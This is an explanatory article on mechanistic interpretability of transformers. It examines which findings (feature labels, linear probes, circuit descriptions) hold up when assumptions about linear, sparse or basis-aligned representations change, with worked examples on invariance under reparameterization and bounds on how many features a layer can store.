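# Which interpretability findings survive a change in assumptions about how neural networks represent information

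## What interpretability findings say and what they assume

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. People design the training procedure but do not write the network's internal workings, so these have to be discovered afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies the numbers a network computes between input and output and the learned weights that produce them. Its findings mostly take one of three forms: a label for an internal unit, a demonstration that a property can be read from the internal numbers, or a description of a set of parts that together carry out a behaviour.

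Interpretability findings depend on assumptions as well as measurements. A researcher may observe that a certain number inside a network was high whenever the text mentioned Paris. To conclude that the network represents Paris at that spot, the researcher also needs a representational assumption, meaning an assumption about the form in which networks store information. The field has revised several such assumptions since 2020. Whether an older finding still holds depends on whether it needed an assumption that changed.

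### Inside a transformer

Most current findings concern transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one point for one input. For convenience, we can treat this list as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

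Layers in a transformer do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the vector after the attention block has made its addition, and where they leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Repeating the step from the bottom up shows that the vector at any layer is the original token vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

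The two kinds of block do different work. An attention block consists of heads that run in parallel, and each head moves information from the residual stream of one token to that of another. An MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") handles each token separately, computing

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂.

The matrix W₁ turns the stream vector into a list that is typically four times as long. The function σ then acts on each entry separately. In the original transformer, σ was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The entries after σ are the neurons. The matrix W₂ then converts the list back to the width of the stream.

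### Which axes mean something

A basis is the set of axes used to describe a vector. A point on a map has different coordinates along north and east than along the local street grid, and both descriptions are correct. The choice of axes is just as free for some activations inside a network, but not for others.

If two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Along axes turned 45 degrees clockwise, the same point has coordinates (√2, 0). ReLU applied along these axes changes nothing, because neither coordinate is negative, and turning the axes back gives (1, −1) again. The choice of axes for ReLU therefore changes what the network computes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis, and reserves the word "neuron" for them. A privileged basis encourages features to align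 with neurons during training, but the paper stresses that it does not guarantee this.

The residual stream has no operation that acts on each coordinate separately. Layers read from it by multiplying it by a matrix W and write to it by adding the output of a matrix V. For any rotation R, we can replace the stream vector h with Rh, every reading matrix W with WRᵀ, and every writing matrix V with RV. Because RᵀR is the identity, WRᵀRh = Wh, so every layer receives the same input as before and the model's behaviour doesn't change, even though the stream's coordinates do. A claim that coordinate 512 of the residual stream represents Paris is therefore less plausible from the outset, since nothing in the function the network computes distinguishes coordinate 512 from a random direction.

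Trained models do not quite fit this argument. Tim Dettmers found that a few residual-stream coordinates in large transformers carry values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. The outliers remained when they removed the axis-dependent part of layer normalisation. Rotating the whole trained model barely changed its loss (its prediction error), and models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers learned about as well as the original. The trained network evidently does not depend on its outlier axes, although something in training tends to produce them.

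They suspect that the cause is Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales each weight's update separately, but they do not claim to have proved it. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, later found a similar effect elsewhere in the transformer. Singh trained copies of a model that started out computing the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The copies stayed indistinguishable under plain gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and the matrices that determine where the heads attend ended up 56% apart. This makes it more plausible that Adam is also the cause in the residual stream, but does not prove it. "No privileged basis" is a safe statement about what a trained network computes, but a less safe prediction of which directions training will favor.

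### Three kinds of finding

A feature label describes what part of a network responds to, as in "this unit responds to Paris". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used automatic descriptions of the MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. A language model had written 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and the one chosen was the one that best helped a second model predict the neuron's actual activations. One neuron in layer 19 is labeled "Washington, D.C.", and another in layer 5 is labeled "various Texas locations".

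Researchers can label units other than neurons. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes four things that researchers call a feature: a neuron, a direction in activation space, a node in a circuit, and an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. A sparse autoencoder is a second model trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a long learned list, its dictionary. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider and colleagues (2026) attach concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation rather than to the whole neuron.

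Suppose a researcher reports that truth can be read from layer 15 of a model. To test this, the researcher would collect true and false statements, run each through the model, record the residual stream at layer 15, and fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to the recorded vectors. The probe is usually logistic regression, which learns a vector w and a constant b and predicts "true" for a recorded vector h when w·h + b is above zero. If the probe does well on statements it was not fitted to, the information is present in a form that a simple function can extract. This does not show that the network uses the information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cautions that probes detect correlations, not causal variables.

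Circuit descriptions are about computation, and a circuit is a subset of a network's parts and the connections between them. Wang and colleagues published a circuit in 2023 for a task called indirect object identification. In this task, a competent model given "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bag to" continues with "Anna". The claim "these heads copy the name" means that certain attention heads take information from the position of "Anna" and add something to the final token's stream that makes "Anna" the likely next word. The parts of a circuit can also be much smaller than heads, such as single neurons. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons with large contributions and hand-picked 23 that had meaningful labels. These fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

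Evidence for a circuit usually comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes an activation while the network is running and observes the downstream effects. Three kinds of intervention are common.

- Ablation removes a part's contribution by overwriting its activation with a constant, either zero or the part's average over a dataset. If the behaviour disappears the part mattered, although setting activations to zero can put the network in a state that ordinary inputs never produce.
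- Patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, for instance from a sentence about Anna into the same sentence about Maria. If the answer switches from Maria to Anna, the copied activation held the information that separates the two sentences.
- Steering strengthens or weakens something inside the network, either by multiplying a neuron's activation or by adding a multiple of some direction to the residual stream. By scaling one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23, Arora and colleagues could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions.

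An intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it still depends on assumptions about representation, because the researcher has to decide beforehand whether to change a neuron, a head or a direction.

### Assumptions that come apart

These premises are often discussed as a single hypothesis, usually the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that much interpretability work assumes this hypothesis, often without stating it, and formalizes one version, in which the network's internal state is the sum of one vector for each concept present. Such names are used for at least six claims: that features exist as discrete units, that they are linear, that they are one-dimensional, that they are sparse, that each unit has one meaning, and that one basis is correct.

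The most basic claim is that features exist as discrete units. Elhage and colleagues, in the 2022 paper on toy models, call this decomposability, meaning that an activation breaks down into features and that what one feature means does not depend on the values of the others. They consider it the most important property because nobody could otherwise reason about part of a network without holding the whole in mind. Features are also hard to define. Their working definition of a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and they concede that this is slightly circular. In 2025 Sharkey and colleagues still listed the lack of a satisfying formal definition among the field's open problems. Barez and colleagues also report a more radical view, that features may emerge from the dynamics of circuits rather than being stored objects.

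Linearity is the claim that each feature has a direction and that activations are sums of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. This goes further than claiming that features are discrete, because discrete features could still combine in more complicated ways. A weak version of linearity covers some concepts, and a strong version covers all of them. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the strong version is known to be false for some models.

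A representation can be linear even if some of its features have more than one dimension. Features' contributions can still add up when one feature needs a plane, with two numbers to say where in the plane the activation lies. An early definition of the linear representation hypothesis included the claim that features are one-dimensional. Sharkey and colleagues recount that later work refuted this claim and that researchers clarified the definition, keeping the claims about adding and scaling.

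A feature is sparse if it is absent from most inputs, as Paris is absent from most sentences. Sparsity doesn't depend on geometry, so a feature could have a direction and still be active half the time. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is unusual in stating sparsity as a formal assumption about the network's representations. More often, researchers adopt the assumption without stating it when they use sparse autoencoders, which look for descriptions with few active entries.

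The assumption that each unit has one meaning can fail even when all the assumptions above hold. One example is a layer with two neurons, which may take negative values, and two features of strengths a and b. If the first feature points along (1, 1)/√2 and the second along (1, −1)/√2, the neurons have the values (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic (they have several unrelated meanings), although the features are discrete, linear and one-dimensional and their directions are at right angles. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes this situation in general terms. Polysemantic neurons are often cited as a sign of superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions, but this layer has no superposition because it stores two features in two dimensions.

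The last claim is that, of the many ways to write the same activation, one is the one the network itself uses. In the two-neuron example, the neuron values and the feature strengths contain the same information, since either can be computed from the other. A privileged basis is a reason to try neurons first. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output, after W₂ has mixed the neurons together, and they hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the gap. This is decent evidence that neurons are a better choice than output coordinates, but it doesn't show that they are the only correct choice. Similarly, Barez and colleagues argue that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several structures involved in refusal.

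These assumptions can be separated, but some depend on others. A feature can have its own neuron only if it has a direction, and it can have a direction only if it is distinct from other features. Linearity can therefore hold even if neurons don't each have a single meaning, but most of the other assumptions fail if features aren't discrete.

The three kinds of finding depend on these assumptions to very different degrees. The entries below are for typical claims, and rewording a claim can change its entry.

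| Assumption | Feature label ("this unit responds to Paris") | Probe result ("truth can be read from layer 15") | Circuit description ("these heads copy the name") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features are discrete units | Yes | No; the researcher defines the property | Partly; the name must be separable from the rest |
| Features are linear | Yes for directions and dictionary entries | Only that a linear function can read the property | Only if the parts are directions or dictionary entries |
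| Features are one-dimensional | Yes; one number stands for the feature | No | Only if the parts are neurons, directions or dictionary entries |
| Features are sparse | Yes for dictionary entries | No | Only if the parts are dictionary entries |
| Each unit has one meaning | Yes | No | Yes, if each head is given a single role |
| One basis is correct | Yes, if the unit is said to be the network's own | No | Not for whole heads; yes for smaller parts said to be the network's own |

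The probe column is nearly empty because the probe result alone is a weak claim. It does not depend on the choice of axes. Rotating every activation from h to Rh and the probe from w to Rw leaves the probe's answers unchanged, since Rw·Rh = w·h. A researcher who also says that the network represents truth as the direction w is assuming both linearity and one-dimensionality.

A circuit made of whole attention heads does not depend on a choice of basis, because the architecture itself separates the heads and rotating the residual stream does not change what each head does. However, Sharkey and colleagues report that heads, like neurons, are often polysemantic, so "these heads copy the name" can be right about the task studied and still poorly describe what the same heads do on other text.

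## What it means for a finding to survive

A published finding usually combines several statements that depend on different assumptions, so one can prove false while another remains true. It helps to split a finding into three parts. The observation is what the researcher measured, or what changed when the researcher intervened. The object is what the researcher names because of that observation, such as a direction, a neuron or a subgraph of the network. The claim is what the researcher concludes about the model.

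*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* contains a simple example that illustrates all three layers of a finding. Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe to the activations at layer 12 of a language model, and the probe correctly labels 92% of new texts as positive or negative in sentiment. The observation is that accuracy. The object is the probe's weight vector w, which the researcher may call "the sentiment direction". The claim might be that the model represents sentiment at layer 12 along w.

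Each part of the finding requires more assumptions than the one before. The probe's accuracy depends on the texts, the labels and the fitting procedure, which don't change when researchers revise their view of how networks store information. Calling w the sentiment direction is riskier, because many weight vectors can reach about the same accuracy while pointing in different directions. Claiming that the model uses the sentiment information is riskier still, because that information could be present at layer 12 without any later layer using it.

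The same distinction between a measured effect and its interpretation applies to interventions. Scaling Arora and colleagues' "say a capital" neuron changed the model's answer to most of their questions. That will remain true whatever the field decides about neurons, but the neuron's label is less secure.

### Four outcomes

When researchers replace a representational assumption, four things can happen to a finding that relied on it, or seemed to. The sentiment probe can illustrate all four.

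- The finding stands. Suppose sentiment turns out to occupy a plane rather than a line. "A linear probe reads sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy" is as true as before, because it never required sentiment to be one-dimensional.
- The finding stands with narrower scope. The researcher may have assumed that sentiment has the same direction in all text. If the direction turns out to vary with the kind of text, and the researcher tested only film reviews, the finding still holds for film reviews.
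- Researchers reinterpret the finding. If sentiment occupies a plane, w is no longer the sentiment direction. It is one of many ways to read a single number from the plane, and the choice of texts and fitting procedure picked it out. The observation is unchanged, but the object is now something else.
- Researchers withdraw the finding. "The model stores sentiment as a single number" cannot be rescued if sentiment needs two numbers, because the statement is the abandoned assumption itself.

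A finding survives if it remains true under the new assumptions, with the same scope or a narrower one. Revising the assumed representation from a line to a plane leaves one wording of a finding true, changes the meaning of another and refutes a third. The outcome therefore depends on how the finding is worded, and it can differ between two papers with identical data.

Reinterpretation is the easiest outcome to miss because the measurement still holds and people can keep using the old label. If honest texts in a test set also tend to be formal, the label "formality" will fit a feature that separates honest from dishonest texts just as well as "honesty" does. *Causality is Key* therefore assigns a label to the combination of a feature and the texts used to test it. A finding can also be withdrawn when its measurement is sound. The same paper cites a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues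 removed properties from the activations of Google's early language model BERT. How easily a probe could read a property did not predict how much the model's performance depended on it. This undercut the inference that a model uses a property because a probe can read it, even though the probes were still accurate.

Philosophers of science have asked a similar question about physics. In the nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel derived equations for light by assuming that light is a vibration in an elastic solid, the ether. Physicists later replaced the ether with Maxwell's electromagnetic field but kept Fresnel's equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) recounts John Worrall's 1989 argument that a theory's mathematical structure carries over in such cases, and that we should believe in that structure without believing the theory's account of what the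 world is made of. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt 1981) describes a related practice in which researchers measure or derive something in several independent ways, look for what stays the same, and work out the conditions under which it does. Agreement means little if the methods are not independent, a problem Wimsatt calls illusory robustness, and this limits the analogy with interpretability. A probe, a steering vector and a sparse autoencoder may agree only because all three assume linear features. Rewriting one network in new coordinates does not provide an independent measurement.

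### An exact test

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives an exact test for what stays the same when we describe a representation differently. It starts from the idea that a claim about a representation should not depend on how someone describes it, so whoever makes the claim must state which changes count as mere changes of description. In this scheme, a claim has four parts.

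- G, the equivalence group, is the set of transformations that count as changes of description. It is a group in the mathematical sense, so combining two of its transformations, or undoing one, gives another member of the set.
- M, the object space, fixes what kind of thing the finding names. This could be a vector with a length, a direction without one, a probe or a plane. It comes with a rule for how the object changes when the activations are transformed.
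- F is the procedure that computes the object from the activations.
- P, the predicate, is the property that the researcher asserts of the object.

Write φ for the representation, m for an object in M and g for any transformation in G. The claim must satisfy

F(g·φ) = g·F(φ) and P(g·m) = P(m).

The first equation requires that transforming the activations and then running the procedure give the same object as running the procedure first and transforming the result. The second requires that a transformed object have the property exactly when the original does. Together they give P(F(g·φ)) = P(g·F(φ)) = P(F(φ)), so the conclusion is the same in every description that G allows.

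Yao and colleagues mainly compare three groups of transformations. The affine group is the largest and contains every change of the form h → Ah + t, where A is any invertible matrix and t is a fixed shift. These changes can stretch axes by different amounts, skew or rotate them, and move the origin. Straight lines stay straight and planes stay planes, but angles and lengths can change. The similarity group allows rotations, reflections, shifts and a single change of scale for the whole space. Angles stay the same, but lengths can change. The isometry group excludes the change of scale, so lengths stay the same too.

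Any claim could pass the test if the researcher chose a small enough group. Yao and colleagues therefore measure a claim's strength by the largest group under which it holds. A claim that holds under every affine change is stronger than one that holds only under isometries, because it depends on fewer assumptions about the representation.

Suppose a researcher takes the average activation on positive texts and subtracts the average on negative texts. An affine change turns each average m into Am + t, so the shifts cancel and the difference vector v becomes Av. The procedure therefore survives every affine change, but which changes a claim about v survives depends on the property claimed. The claim that v is not zero holds under every affine change. The claim that v is at right angles to the difference vector for topic holds only under similarities, and the claim that v has length 4 holds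 only under isometries.

Other procedures give results that depend on how the axes are scaled. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions along which activations vary most. If the variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the leading direction is the first axis. Stretching the second axis by a factor of 3 raises its variance from 1 to 9, which makes it the leading direction.

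Yao and colleagues audited the quantities that researchers commonly compute and recorded the largest group of transformations that leaves each one unchanged. The rows below are the most useful for interpretability findings.

| Quantity | Largest group that preserves it | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank (how many dimensions the activations span once their mean is subtracted) | Affine | Only which vectors are combinations of others |
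| Rank above a relative threshold | Similarity | Ratios between variances |
| Cosine, angle, being at right angles | Similarity | A way of measuring angles |
| Norm, distance | Isometry | A fixed scale |
| Rank above an absolute threshold | Isometry | A fixed scale |
| Reconstruction loss | Isometry | The length of the error |

A small choice of method can weaken a claim about rank. Exact rank holds under the largest group, but noisy activations rarely lie exactly in a smaller space, so researchers usually count only the dimensions with enough variance. If the threshold is "1% of the largest variance", the claim holds only under the similarity group, and if it is "variance above 0.5", only under the isometry group.

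Reconstruction loss matters because sparse autoencoders are trained to reduce it. If a researcher stretches the activations and adjusts a trained autoencoder's weights to match, the same dictionary entries will be active with the same strengths. But the reconstruction errors stretch too, so the training objective penalises some of them more heavily than before. An autoencoder trained from scratch on the stretched activations could therefore learn a different dictionary.

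### A worked example

Take activations with two coordinates and stretch the second axis by 3, so that (x, y) becomes (x, 3y). This is an affine change but not a similarity. Let u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) be the difference vectors for two properties. Their cosine is

(1·1 + 1·(−1)) / (√2·√2) = 0,

so they are at right angles, which a researcher might take as a sign that the model keeps the two properties apart. After the stretch they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and their cosine is (1 − 9)/(√10·√10) = −0.8. The vectors now point in nearly opposite directions, although the stretch lost no information and dividing by 3 would undo it. The two vectors still span the whole plane, so their rank is 2 in both descriptions.

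Probes change differently. The probe w = (1, 1) reads the value w·u = 2 from u. The stretch triples the second coordinate, so the probe's second entry must be divided by 3 to read the same value. The probe becomes (1, 1/3), and 1·1 + (1/3)·3 is still 2. In general, when a matrix A transforms the activations, difference vectors change from v to Av and probes change from w to A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A.

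Before the stretch, w and u were the same pair of numbers, with a cosine of 1. Afterwards their cosine is

2 / (√(10/9)·√10) = 0.6.

The claim "The probe found the same direction as the difference vector" was true in one description and false in the other, although the probe outputs the same value in both. The mistake is easy to make because software stores both the probe and the difference vector as lists of d numbers. Yao and colleagues point to studies that compare the two by cosine, which makes sense only if the researcher has chosen a way to measure angles. Other studies add probe weights directly to activations, which also requires a fixed scale.

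### What the architecture leaves open

Whether a researcher may ignore stretches depends partly on the network. Yao and colleagues require G to contain every transformation that the architecture can absorb into its weights without changing the model's outputs. A researcher may add other transformations to G but cannot leave any of these out if the claim is to be about the function the model computes.

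In the residual stream, the normalisation step limits which changes of coordinates leave the network's function unchanged. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, describes which rotations two common versions allow. RMSNorm divides the stream vector by a measure of its size, so it allows any rotation once its per-coordinate weights have moved into the neighbouring matrices. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so it allows only rotations that leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place. Neither version allows an uneven stretch, because that changes the sizes of different vectors by different factors. The architecture therefore does not rule out claims about angles in the residual stream.

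The queries and keys inside an attention head have more freedom. The head computes a query q from one token and a key k from another, and the product q·k determines how much the first token attends to the second. If W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys, we can replace W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with Λ⁻ᵀW_K for any invertible matrix Λ. Each query then becomes Λq and each key becomes Λ⁻ᵀk. Since

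(Λq)·(Λ⁻ᵀk) = q·k,

every attention score stays the same, and so does the model's output.

A query (1, 1) has a score of 2 with the key (1, 1) and a score of 0 with the key (1, −1). If we multiply the second coordinate of every key by 3 and divide the second coordinate of every query by 3, the keys become (1, 3) and (1, −3), the query becomes (1, 1/3), and the scores are still 2 and 0. But the cosine between the keys changes from 0 to −0.8. The angle between two keys is therefore not a property of the function the model computes.

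Many language models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. This restricts the allowed changes. If every pair rotates at a different rate, each pair can only be rotated or scaled as a whole. But different pairs can still be scaled by different amounts, which can change the angle between two keys. Scaling the second pair by 3 turns the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) into (1, 0, 3, 0) and (1, 0, −3, 0), and their cosine again falls from 0 to −0.8.

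This has consequences for KeyDiff, a method from 2025 that saves memory by discarding some of a model's stored keys. It chooses which to discard by their cosines with one another. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that it works, but they show that two sets of weights that compute the same function can lead it to discard different tokens. They propose comparing two keys by how much the attention score changes, on average, when one replaces the other:

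d(k₁, k₂)² = average over queries q of (q·(k₁ − k₂))².

For the single query in the example, q·(k₁ − k₂) is 2 both before and after the stretch.

### Tests on trained networks

Experiments suggest the problem is large enough to matter in practice. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, multiplied its hidden activations by an invertible matrix and put the inverse into the final classifier. The predictions were identical, but the cosine between two hidden activations changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also listed each activation's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The number of neighbours on both lists, divided by the number on either, averaged 0.72. Cain describes this as roughly 28% of neighbours changing, but it means losing between one and two of the ten. The experiment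 relies on the next step being purely linear, so it does not carry over directly to a transformer's residual stream.

Karasan's experiment concerns the residual stream and tests parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many components of a set of activations are more than noise. The method shuffles each coordinate's values separately among the tokens and keeps the components with more variance than their shuffled counterparts. The choice of axes affects the shuffled variances but not the real ones. Suppose the activations vary along only one direction. If that direction is an axis, shuffling leaves its variance unchanged, so the method counts zero components. If the direction is spread over three coordinates, shuffling breaks the correlation between them, and the method counts one component, given 40 or more tokens and the usual 5% threshold.

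Karasan rotated the residual streams of five language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and checked that their outputs stayed the same. In the median comparison, the component count changed for 79% of passages. It typically changed by only 2 components out of about 39, but this was enough to affect a score that used the count to judge whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question. In the median comparison, 26% of these judgements flipped. Repeating the shuffle with new random numbers, without a rotation, flipped none of 1,200. Two scores that do not depend on the axes barely changed and distinguished the passages about as well. "This passage has 39 components" therefore describes activations in one set of coordinates, but researchers should withdraw it as a claim about the model.

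Researchers sometimes rank a network's components by how steeply the loss changes with their weights, but this ranking can also change when the network's function does not. If a component's weights enter only through a product BA, dividing A by c and multiplying B by c leaves the function unchanged but multiplies the gradient for A by c. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that if each component can be rescaled separately in this way, the scales can be chosen to produce any ranking.

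### One particular set of weights

Yao and colleagues argue that if a quantity differs between sets of weights that compute the same function, it describes one set of weights and the procedure that produced it, rather than the function. The angles between a model's keys are one example. Yao and colleagues do not ask researchers to stop measuring these angles, and they agree that training returns a single set of weights and that the angles are facts about the model people use. To claim anything more general, a researcher has to show that the quantity is stable across random seeds and training runs, which they say researchers rarely do.

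Under this reply, geometry that training reliably produces can still be informative. For instance, we can learn something about training from the outlier coordinates of the residual stream, even if we learn little from them about the function the network computes.

An unstable quantity can also be useful to someone who monitors a single model, as long as the weights stay the same. But compression can change the weights. Karasan notes that the compression methods QuaRot and SpinQuant rotate the residual stream and build the rotation into the neighbouring weights. A probe fitted before compression would need the same rotation to keep working. A component count from parallel analysis could change even if someone recomputed it on the compressed model.

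Separately trained models are a harder case, because there may be no simple transformation between them. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) studies models that give exactly the same next-token probabilities. Each model turns a text x into a vector f(x), assigns a vector g(y) to each possible next token y, and makes the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Earlier work had shown that if these vectors vary in every available dimension, the text vectors of two such models differ only by an invertible linear map. *All or None* drops that condition, allows the models to have different widths, and proves that the linear relation still holds for the parts of the vectors that affect the output. The remaining parts can differ in other ways.

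Under suitable conditions, certain linear patterns therefore appear in all of these models or in none. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". This result strongly supports findings about such patterns, but it requires identical probabilities, which separately trained models do not have in practice. Karasan cites a 2025 result by Nielsen and colleagues that models with nearly identical output distributions need not have similar representations. For real models, researchers therefore have to check directly whether a pattern recurs across training runs.

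## What "linear representation" can mean

Researchers use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" for several claims about neural networks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from 2025. A finding that depends on one of these claims may be unaffected if another is false.

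Four claims are common.

- Constant offsets: changing one concept and nothing else always moves the vector in the same direction. The classic example comes from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".
- Linear accessibility: a linear function of the activation gives the feature's value. Linear probes test this.
- Additive composition: the activation is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.
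- Effective intervention: adding a vector to the activation changes one concept in the model's output and, ideally, leaves the others alone.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false, even when the representation is a single number. Suppose a network stores two yes-or-no features, a and b, as h = a + 2b. The four combinations give h the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Composition is additive, and switching a on always raises h by 1, so the offset is constant. But a is on when h is 1 or 3 and off when h is 0 or 2. No single threshold on h separates those two sets, so a linear probe cannot read a even though the network stores it linearly. Adding 1 to h is also an unreliable way to switch a on. It works if a was off, but if a was already on and b was off, it changes h from 1 to 2, which switches a off and b on.

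Accessibility can also hold without additivity. Suppose the activation is (a, b, ab). A probe can read a from the first coordinate and b from the second. But switching a on moves the activation by (1, 0, 0) when b is off and by (1, 0, 1) when b is on, so a has no constant offset. We could restore additivity by counting "a and b together" as a third feature, so whether additivity holds depends on what counts as a feature. If later layers ignore the first coordinate, changing it has no effect on the output, even though a probe can still read a from it.

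### How many features fit

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many dimensions a layer needs to store features linearly, and how many more it needs if a linear function must be able to read them. They write the strengths of m features as z₁, …, z_m. Under linear representation, the activation is

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

where aᵢ is feature i's representation vector. Under linear accessibility, each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·h differs from zᵢ by less than some tolerance ε. At most k features are active at once.

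If the decoder can be nonlinear, a constant multiple of k log(m/k) dimensions is enough. This result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder finds the list of strengths with the smallest total absolute value among those that could have produced h. This recovers the features exactly, but the decoder's output is not a linear function of h.

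Linear decoding needs more room. Garg and colleagues prove that O(k² log m) dimensions are enough and that the number required is at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), so long as ε isn't too small. The k² comes from interference. A probe for feature i returns

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over the other active features j.

The sum stays below ε if each overlap bᵢ·aⱼ is below ε/k. Fitting m vectors with overlaps that small takes a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m / ε². The lower bound holds because, with too few dimensions, some probe must overlap substantially with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so their errors add up.

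As an example, take a million features that are each 0 or 1, with at most ten active. A tolerance of 0.5 is enough to tell 0 from 1. Overlaps must then be below 0.5/10 = 0.05, so that nine other active features contribute less than 0.45. The proof uses random vectors with entries ±1/√d, and with its constants such vectors exist when

d = 4 ln(1,000,000) / 0.05² ≈ 22,100.

That is about 45 features per dimension, which supports superposition. But if 20 features can be active at once, overlaps must be below 0.025, and the same construction needs about 88,400 dimensions. The nonlinear formula k ln(m/k), which leaves out an unspecified constant factor, rises only from about 115 to about 216. The lower bound means that no arrangement of vectors can avoid nearly quadratic growth in k.

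These bounds cover every possible combination of active features. A network that only has to read features correctly on most text could use fewer dimensions. The lower bound still holds when the probe has a threshold and an activation function such as ReLU, so it also applies to single neurons in the next layer.

The gap matters for findings that infer how a network stores a feature from whether a linear probe can read it. The network may store a feature along a direction even when the probe fails, because there is too much interference for any linear function to read it. A successful probe shows that the feature is accessible, but the activation may not be a sum of feature vectors, as in the example (a, b, ab).

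Even when a feature is both stored and readable linearly, its probe may point in a different direction from the one it is stored in. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy", whose representation vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1) and whose probe vectors are (1, −1) and (0, 1). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 has the activation (5, 3), and the probes correctly return 5 − 3 = 2 and 3. Each probe has to be at right angles to the other feature's representation vector, but the two representation vectors can be at any angle that keeps them distinct. Garg and colleagues prove that every feature's probe can be almost at right angles to its own representation vector, even when all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction. This can't happen if all the probe and representation vectors have length close to 1 and the tolerance for error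 is small. The claim that a model stores truth along the probe's weights therefore depends on assumptions about both additivity and the vectors' lengths.

### How much depends on additivity

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 toy-models paper, gave a revised definition of linear representation that no longer requires features to be one-dimensional. The definition has two parts. Composition as addition means the network represents several features at once by adding their vectors. Intensity as scaling means a stronger feature has a longer vector in the same direction.

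If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, for example, each day lies on a ray from the origin. Moving along the ray changes how strongly the day is present, and changing the angle changes the day. A researcher who looks for Tuesday will still find a direction for it. Olah therefore expected most interpretability work to adapt to multidimensional features with little change. If additivity failed, however, he wrote that researchers would be "back to the drawing board" and would have to revisit basic questions such as how to think about weights.

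This is because multiplying h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ by a weight matrix W gives z₁Wa₁ + z₂Wa₂, so a researcher can compute feature 1's contribution without knowing anything about feature 2. But in the (a, b, ab) example, the effect of switching a on depends on b. Olah's ranking of the two risks is convincing for circuits built from directions and for dictionaries of features. The ranking matters much less for a probe's accuracy, which doesn't require additivity.

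Olah considered adding a requirement that a linear function can approximately read each feature's strength, but was unsure whether it belonged in the definition. Garg and colleagues' bounds show that this would be a substantial addition.

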